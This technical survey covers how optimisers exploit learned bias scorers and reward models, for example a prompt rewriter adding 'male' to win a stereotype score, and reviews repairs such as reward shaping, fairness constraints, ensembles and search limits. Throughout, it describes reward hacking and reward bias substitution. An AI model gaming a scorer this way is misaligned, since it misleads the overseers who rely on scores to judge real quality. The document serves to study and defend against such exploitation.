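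However, such a trace need not cause harm. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) found that a common measure of bias in embeddings did not correlate with unequal performance in the applications that used them, and recommended testing the applications directly. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) found that the correlation can depend on the dataset. Internal measurements that had correlated strongly with bias on a task no longer did so when taken from a different dataset (r² = 0.025).

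Whether a better score means less bias also depends on the task. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the 2020 comparison using the same words in both measurements. The correlation was moderate to high for working out whom a pronoun refers to, but weak or absent for detecting hate speech. Even for pronouns, the study advised against replacing the task's own bias test with the internal measure.

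In *Fair on the Surface?*, Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) had six large language models recommend books, films and games to users whose histories stayed the same while the prompt changed their stated gender, age or race. They measured how much the recommendations and the models' internal numbers changed. Averaged over the models, the correlation between the two changes was only 0.04 to 0.22, depending on the product and attribute.

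Some users got similar lists despite a relatively large internal change. But the researchers set the boundary between large and small from the data, so a "large" change may still be tiny in absolute terms. The more common problem was that changing one attribute often visibly altered much of the list.

The same study also shows why an internal measure is a poor target. The researchers adjusted two models' internal numbers to remove a direction associated with gender. In one test with films, this cut the internal difference to about an eighth, but the difference between the recommendation lists more than doubled, from 0.36 to 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1. The lists also diverged further in the other two conditions with direct measurements. An operator optimising the internal measure would have recorded a success even though users' recommendations had become more unequal.

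Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave a language model 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant had a typically Black or typically White name. It approved 27.1% of the applications with Black names and 27.3% of those with White names. The decision differed in only 22 pairs, 12 in favour of the White name and 10 in favour of the Black name, a split that chance easily explains (p = 0.83). With this many pairs, the approval rates are unlikely to differ by more than about one percentage point on applications like these.

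Inside the model, the difference between the two versions grew through most of the layers. The researchers multiplied this difference by up to 40 and added it to the middle layers while the model processed applications it had approved under White names. Nearly all the approvals became denials. Similar changes in the opposite direction had little effect. In a second model, the effect was strongest for applications with Black names, and in a third the method produced no reliable reversals.

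These interventions show that the internal difference can affect decisions, but the model doesn't amplify it this way on its own. Some changes to the instructions also led to unequal approval rates without calling for unequal treatment. This finding matters more in practice because a prompt rewriter constantly changes wording. An operator who has tested a generator for fairness with users' original prompts should therefore repeat the test with the optimiser's prompts.

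## Making exploitation harder

An operator who has found an exploit can repair the scorer, restrict the optimiser or change what the loop rewards. Researchers developed most of the repairs for general reward models, and few have tried them on anything that measures social bias. A serious objection to repairing one fault at a time is that the optimiser may then exploit another.

### Subtracting a false cue

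The lightest repair leaves the scorer's training alone and removes one false cue from its calculations. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, call their version *mechanistic reward shaping*. For a preference for long answers, it works as follows:

1. The developer writes contrast pairs that differ only in the cue, such as a concise and a wordy version of the same correct answer.
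2. The reward model processes both versions, and the developer records its hidden state h, the list of numbers from which it calculates the reward.
3. The developer averages the hidden states of the wordy answers, subtracts the average for the concise ones and scales the result to length 1. This gives p, the direction in which wordiness moves the hidden state.
4. For every new answer, the model removes the part of h that lies along p before it calculates the reward.

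The last step uses the formula

h_new = h − α(p · h)p,

where α is the strength of the correction, normally 1.

The method is especially easy to apply to a scorer like DJ-PO's, which calculates w · e + b from an embedding e. Putting the corrected embedding into that formula gives

s_new = [w − α(w · p)p] · e + b.

The developer can therefore change the 768 weights once, and the scorer runs as fast as before.

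The choice of contrast pairs matters a lot. Suppose an embedding had only two numbers. The first is 1 if the prompt describes the person and 0 if it doesn't. The second is 1 if the person's gender is unusual for the job, −1 if it is usual, and 0 if the prompt leaves it open. The weights are 0.3 and 0.2, b is 0, and a higher score means less stereotyped.

| Prompt | Embedding | Score before | Score without the first number |
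|---|---|---|---|
| CEO | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Male CEO | (1, −1) | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| Female CEO | (1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Elderly CEO | (1, 0) | 0.3 | 0 |

Pairs that cover both genders and both kinds of job would average to the direction (1, 0), and removing it correctly puts "male CEO" below "CEO". But "elderly CEO" also loses its credit, although DJ-PO's designers counted age as a form of diversity.

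A developer who used only the pair "CEO" and "male CEO" would get a different direction, and both weights would become 0.25. "Male CEO" would then score 0, the same as "CEO", so the repair would pass an obvious test. But "left-handed CEO" would still score 0.25 for an irrelevant description. If the scorer had learned only the false cue, a complete repair would give every prompt the same score.

Fein and colleagues tested the method on five general reward models, not on stereotype scorers. They had each model choose the best of 64 answers. On one set of prompts, the average size of the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.10 to 0.04. On mathematics questions it fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and the accuracy of the chosen answers rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. The length correction lowered average accuracy on a general benchmark from 70.1% to 69.3%. The researchers counted any loss below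 5 points as acceptable, which is generous, since about 5 points separate the top five models on that benchmark.

The best correction strength varied between models. A correction for overconfidence was meant to make a model prefer "confidence: high" only on correct answers. At full strength, it raised the correlation between preferred confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model but lowered it from 0.27 to 0.10 in another. The second model did better at half strength.

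The method failed for sycophancy, meaning agreement with users whether or not they are right. Fein and colleagues could not reduce agreement with wrong users without also reducing agreement with right ones or doing some other damage. They expect the same difficulty with fairness, though they did not test it. The "male CEO" error suggests they are right, because how much credit a scorer should give "male" depends on the job.

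### Training the scorer to ignore a cue

A developer who can retrain the scorer has stronger tools. Li and colleagues designed a method called DIR, which trains a reward model to maximise

I(preference; prompt and responses) − λ I(preference; b).

The symbol I stands for *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The preference is the model's prediction of which response people chose, and b is the cue, such as which response is longer. The weight of the correction is λ. The second term is zero if the model's choices carry no information about the cue.

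Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly for long texts, so DIR estimates them. For the first term, it uses the ordinary reward-model loss. For the second, it adds a small network that tries to guess the cue from the reward model's hidden states. If H_i are the hidden states for pair i and q is the probability that the network assigns, the penalty is the average over all pairs of

log q(b_i | H_i) − (average over j of log q(b_j | H_i)).

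One method trains a guesser to predict the cue from the reward model's hidden states. It compares how well each guess fits its own pair with how well it fits the pairs in general, and the difference is near zero when the hidden states contain no information about the cue. Training alternates between improving the guesser and changing the reward model to make guessing harder. Unlike subtracting one direction, this method can remove a cue that the model has encoded in a complicated way.

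Li and colleagues tested DIR on length, sycophancy and formatting, again in general reward models. DIR requires retraining, a second network and a label for the cue on every pair. For a stereotype scorer, the training data may be the bigger obstacle. In data like DJ-PO's, most prompts that describe the person deserve high scores, so penalising the scorer for reacting to descriptions would discourage it from learning the correct labels as well as the false cue.

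DIR also needs someone to name the cue. In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) propose avoiding this by comparing several annotators. Their method keeps only the text features that all the annotators respond to. Ng and colleagues prove that this isolates the legitimate features if every annotator uses all of those features and no false cue influences all of them. The proof also assumes that each annotator's judgment is a weighted sum of features. The experiments focused on the easier case where the cue is known.

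The condition about shared cues is serious for social bias, because a widely held stereotype is a cue that all the annotators might share. The method could not distinguish such a stereotype from a shared value.

### Training on the optimiser's failures

The developer can add training examples that contradict the false cue. For DJ-PO, these would include pairs that rank "female CEO" above "male CEO" and "male nurse" above "female nurse". The developer can train on these pairs with the ordinary reward-model loss. For paraphrases that lead to the same pictures, the developer can add the squared difference between their scores to the loss, so that training pulls the scores together. If DJ-PO's frozen encoder doesn't capture how gender and job combine, the developer would have to train the encoder too, which takes more data.

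The optimiser's high-scoring prompts can supply examples of faults that nobody has thought of. In the earlier example, a phrase that wrongly earns a high score occurs in 1% of candidates but wins 63% of searches over 100 candidates. People would see the phrase about once if they labelled 100 random candidates, but about 63 times if they labelled the winners of 100 searches. They should rate the pictures made from those prompts, because the scorer's rating of the wording is in doubt. The developer then adds their ratings to the training data, retrains the scorer and runs the search again.

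Research on reasoning models uses a similar cycle. *Evidence-Augmented Policy Optimization with Reward Co-Evolution for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) has a reward model rate the evidence that a language model extracts from long documents. It then retrains the reward model on examples from the language model's current output, keeping those whose ratings are consistent with the outcome. This works because the outcome of a reasoning task is easy to check. There is no correct answer to check a picture of a CEO against, so each round of retraining a stereotype scorer would need new human ratings, and their cost would probably limit the number of rounds.

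*EvoRS* (2026) draws on earlier work to argue that a scorer's accuracy on fixed examples doesn't ensure that it stays informative as the optimised model changes. This is a good reason to retrain the scorer on optimised inputs. Developers should still compare the result with retraining on ordinary examples, because ordinary data accounted for most of the improvement in *RewardExplainer*.

### Several scorers

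An ensemble makes the search satisfy several scorers at once. One common rule is

S = average score − λ × standard deviation,

so that disagreement lowers the total. Suppose a prompt gets scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 from three scorers because its wording fools one of them. The average is 0.40 and the standard deviation 0.36, so with λ = 1 the prompt gets 0.04. A better prompt with scores of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30 gets 0.31 and wins.

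The rule can't detect an error that all the scorers share. If each of them gives "male CEO" a small undeserved increase, their scores match and the penalty is close to zero. Three scorers trained on DJ-PO's 120 prompts would probably share this error, so the members of an ensemble need different annotators and training prompts. Fein and colleagues point out that ensembles of reward models moderate rewards in general but can't target one false cue. The penalty also lowers the reward for unusual prompts whose scores differ for good reason, which in a debiasing system may include some of the best prompts. Collecting three independent sets of labels is expensive, although three small text scorers cost little to run.

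### Requiring equal treatment of groups

Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, did test their remedy on social bias. Their method, FARO, trains a general reward model on human preferences and requires it to predict those preferences about equally well for different demographic groups. Let q_i be the average probability that the model gives to the response people chose, across the comparisons that belong to group i. The simplest version requires

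|q_1 − q_i| ≤ γ_i

for every other group i, where γ_i is the largest gap allowed. During training, each violated constraint adds a penalty to the loss, and the weight of the penalty grows for as long as the violation lasts. A stricter version also separates the pairs that the model ranks correctly from those it doesn't. Another compares groups only within the same level of a permitted attribute, such as age. All of them need demographic labels for the comparisons, and the guarantee is weakest when the smallest group has few examples.

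The researchers trained on PRISM, a set of preferences grouped by demographic attributes, and tested on BBQ, whose ambiguous questions give too little information to choose between two people. Gemma-2-2b, a small language model, had a bias score of 14.7 on these questions. With FARO, the score fell to between 6.8 and 13.0, depending on the constraint, while accuracy changed by about one point at most. The score also fell for two other models, from 11.9 to between 9.0 and 10.9 in one and from 11.4 to between 8.0 and 10.9 in the other.

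The comparison was with the original language models, not with reward models trained on the same preferences without constraints, so some of the improvement may come from the preference training itself.

In a second test, the reward model picked one of ten generated texts about people from many groups, and a separate classifier rated toxicity. The best version of FARO reduced toxicity by 81% for Gemma but by only 8% and 9% for the other two models. Choosing among ten texts is weak optimisation, so neither test shows how the scorer would perform under strong optimisation.

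Choi and colleagues also prove that optimisation can widen the fairness gap between groups by at most √(2 KL), where KL is the divergence from the original model. This bound doesn't constrain best-of-10, where the KL divergence is 1.4. The formula then allows an increase of 1.67, but a gap between two probabilities can't be larger than 1.

The constraint also doesn't remove stereotypes that all groups share. If people in every group prefer pictures of male CEOs, a reward model that predicts this preference equally well for every group satisfies the constraint. FARO corrects differences in how well the model serves each group, but a stereotype scorer needs labels that identify the stereotype.

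### Restricting the search

The optimiser is often the easiest part to change, and limiting it can work even against faults nobody has identified. The simplest limit is to try few candidates, as DJ-PO does. An operator can also restrict which changes the rewriter may make.

The table extends the earlier best-of-n example, in which 1% of candidates contained a phrase that made them outscore the rest without advancing the target. Suppose a list of permitted edits reduces the phrase's frequency to 0.1% but also excludes some good rewrites, so that real progress varies 20% less between candidates. These figures are invented. The scorer's correlation with the target stays at 0.49.

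| Candidates | Average real gain, any wording | Average real gain, permitted edits only |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| 25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 0.00 | 0.47 |

In a short search, the restriction loses more real gain than it protects. With 100 candidates it nearly doubles the real gain, and with 1,000 most searches still select the exploit. An operator trying only three rewrites might therefore do better without the restriction, if the scorer's faults are as rare as this one.

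A limit on the number of changed words is of limited use against exploits. Turning "CEO" into "male CEO" takes one word, while a careful description of an unusual CEO might take ten. The limit mainly keeps the prompt close to the user's request. Limits on KL divergence have a similar drawback. Choi and colleagues describe how a strong limit in their own method keeps the model close to its original state, including its social bias.

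The strictest list would contain only attributes with target proportions, and the system would draw from it at random. It could add "female" to half of all CEO prompts and leave the rest of each prompt unchanged. The system would not need a learned score to choose the wording, so there would be no score to exploit. It would still need a rule for prompts where the addition would be wrong, such as historical scenes. The generator may also ignore the added word.

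Operators can also stop the search where the human ratings in an audit peak. This bases the decision to stop directly on the target, but each check requires human ratings, and the operator should confirm the stopping point with new pictures.

Finally, the loop needs a separate test of whether the rewrite keeps the user's meaning. Adding a meaning score to the bias score isn't enough, as *MO-GRPO* (2025) illustrates for general rewards. Given several rewards, the common training method GRPO tended to optimise those that varied most and neglect the others. In a translation task, it increased readability and ignored consistency with the source text.

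The same thing can happen when a system picks the best of several rewrites. If their bias scores range from 0.1 to 0.7 and their meaning scores only from 0.85 to 0.95, the sum depends almost entirely on the bias score. *MO-GRPO* rescales the rewards so that each has equal influence. For meaning, a pass-or-fail test is safer, because a rewrite that removes the CEO should fail even if it is free of stereotypes. But if a learned model applies the test, the search can exploit that model's errors too.

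### Rewarding a set of outputs

Rewarding outputs one at a time can make them nearly identical, even when each one is good. In one experiment in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), a language model trained against a general text scorer got high ratings from a separate judge, but 94% of its answers began with the same line.

*Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* changes the reward itself. The method, MultiMaxPO, retrains an image generator's weights, so it does not optimise prompts. For each image x_i in a set of k, a classifier estimates the probability r_d(x_i) that the person belongs to category d. The score of the set is

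G = Σ_d max_i r_d(x_i),

which takes the best example of each category and adds up the results.

If the two categories are women and men, one clear picture of each gives a score of 2, and two clear pictures of men give a score of 1. During training, an image receives credit only if it raises the best score in some category, so a second, equally clear picture of a man receives none.

This rewards balance without anyone having to set a bonus for women. If the generator draws a woman with probability q and the classifier makes no mistakes, the expected score is

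[1 − (1 − q)^k] + [1 − q^k].

For sets of five, the score is 1.41 when 10% of the people are women and 1.94 when half are. It is 1 if they are all men or all women, so the optimiser can't raise the score by replacing one uniform set with the other. For sets of one (k = 1), the score is always 1, so balance gives no advantage.

The researchers trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on five categories of perceived race and tested it on 200 new occupation prompts. The scores below measure how evenly the categories appear across all the images, where 1 means equal shares. CLIP supplied the training reward, and the researchers did not use the other two classifiers in training.

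| Reward used in training | CLIP | Vision-language model | FairFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| Each image scored separately | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| Number of images in each category, as in *HoloFair* | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Best example of each category (MultiMaxPO) | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.77 |

Measures of image quality and match to the prompt stayed about the same. The gains on a second generator, FLUX.1-dev, were smaller. Both independent classifiers also showed a large improvement, so the generator did more than learn to exploit CLIP.

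However, these scores combine all the occupations, so a generator that drew only White CEOs, only Black cleaners and so on could get a perfect score. The improvement was much smaller for single prompts. All five categories appeared in 19% of the 16-image batches, up from 9% before training, whereas a perfectly balanced generator would reach 86%.

The classifier that assigns the categories can still be exploited. A search for the highest "Asian" score may favour the most typical face, or clothing and backgrounds that the classifier associates with Asian people. The set would then score as more varied even though each picture was more stereotyped. Other classifiers might make the same mistake, and the researchers left human evaluation to future work.

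They did find one warning sign when they increased the set size k. All three scores rose steeply up to k = 5, but beyond that the CLIP score kept rising while the two independent scores levelled off. They chose k = 5, the smallest set that can contain every category, instead of the value with the highest training reward.

Like other set-level scores, this one does not measure anything outside its categories, and it can only rebalance people whom the generator already draws sometimes. It also takes a lot of compute, because each evaluation needs at least as many images as there are categories. A prompt rewriter with ten candidates and five categories would need at least 50 images for each user prompt.

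### Revising the judge's instructions

When the scorer is a language model with a written rubric, the operator can repair it by editing the rubric. *Toward Evaluative Thinking* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) automates this with Meta Policy Optimization (MPO). A second language model periodically reads a sample of the outputs, their scores and the current rubric, and looks for signs that the model in training is exploiting the rubric. It then writes new or more detailed criteria and merges them into one revised rubric.

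In the main experiment, a small language model learned to write argumentative essays, and the rubric changed 40 times, once every 10 batches. GPT-4o then compared the essays. With judges of the same size, models trained with MPO did better than those trained with fixed rubrics, including one that an expert had written. The experiment did not involve social bias, and its judges had 32 or 72 billion parameters, far more than the model being trained.

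A changing rubric makes scores hard to compare over time. Scores in the essay experiment rose partly because later rubrics had more criteria and awarded more points. A loop that uses a fixed acceptance threshold would need a new one after each rubric revision.

Other researchers keep part of the judge fixed. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), on image generation, argues that a frozen judge with an explicit rubric helps to reduce reward hacking because the standard stays the same while the generator changes. But any loopholes in the standard stay the same too. *Self-Evolving Language Models through Co-evolved Discriminative Rubrics* keeps the judge frozen but trains a separate model to write the criteria. That model earns a reward of 1 when its criteria lead the judge to rank a pair of answers correctly, and 0 otherwise.

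An operator of a stereotype judge could reject any revised rubric that fails to handle the newest exploits or no longer ranks a fixed set of contrast pairs correctly. People would need to supply the correct rankings.

### When one repair creates another fault

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, raise the main objection to repairing faults one at a time. False cues tend to occur together, so when a repair stops one from raising the score, the search may exploit a related one.

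Their main experiment used a general text reward model and changed a language model's weights. They subtracted a length penalty from the reward,

R_new = R − λ × (number of tokens / 100),

and trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with λ set to 0, 4 and 8, four times each. As the penalty increased from 0 to 8, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, and scores on a multiple-choice test of knowledge did not change. By those two measures, the repair had worked.

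Other measures got worse. The model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and became a worse predictor of whether the model was right. On open-ended factual questions, accuracy fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty had left confidence and accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused these changes. Sycophancy did not change significantly.

Confidence may have risen because the search turned to confident wording, which the reward model favours, or because the model dropped phrases such as "I'm not sure" as an easy way to save words. These averages don't separate the two explanations, but in either case, anyone who tested only length would have concluded that the result was a success.

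Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no test on a fixed set of texts can always detect the problem. They construct four cases in which all the scores on the fixed set are identical, even if the tester knows the true quality of every text. The cases differ only in the model that the optimiser starts from. After optimisation, one repair succeeds, one succeeds but strengthens another fault, one replaces the fault with another, and one overcorrects and lowers true quality. Passing a fixed test therefore can't guarantee a successful repair, though the proof doesn't mean that fixed tests are usually misleading.

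Two published repairs show that the gap matters in practice. One, a statistical correction for length, reduced the average correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037 when all prompts were pooled. But an optimiser compares answers to the same prompt, and in those comparisons the four most recent reward models all ended up favouring shorter answers. For three of them, this new preference was stronger than the original one. The other repair was mechanistic reward shaping, which three of the five researchers had helped to develop. It improved true quality with four of five reward models.

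The researchers then examined 30 published works on repairing preference learning. Five, including these two re-tests, showed true quality falling in at least one setting. Twelve others measured an improvement after optimisation but did not check enough other features to rule out substitution. The remaining 13 did not measure true quality after optimisation.

The researchers propose testing a repaired scorer on the outputs an optimiser produces when using it. Developers should run the scorer in a best-of-n search or a short training run, with at least two different starting models. They should measure true quality and other features that might have changed, and report whether the repair changed the scale of the scores. For text models, the researchers suggest that these features include at least length, confidence and sycophancy.

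The experiments did not include stereotype scorers, but the procedure is easy to apply to them. After correcting the "male CEO" error, DJ-PO's operator could run the same search with the old and new scorers, using two different language models as rewriters. The operator would then audit both sets of results, including the ages, religions and ethnic origins that the rewriters add.

The acceptance threshold would also need checking. In the two-number example, the repair lowered the score for "female CEO" from 0.5 to 0.2, so a threshold of 0.3 would then wrongly reject that prompt.

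This test is still needed when many faults are corrected together. As Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge, even a thorough test can rule out substitution only among the features it measures. If the operator's list omitted age, a repaired loop that had stopped adding "male" but started making every CEO young would pass the test.
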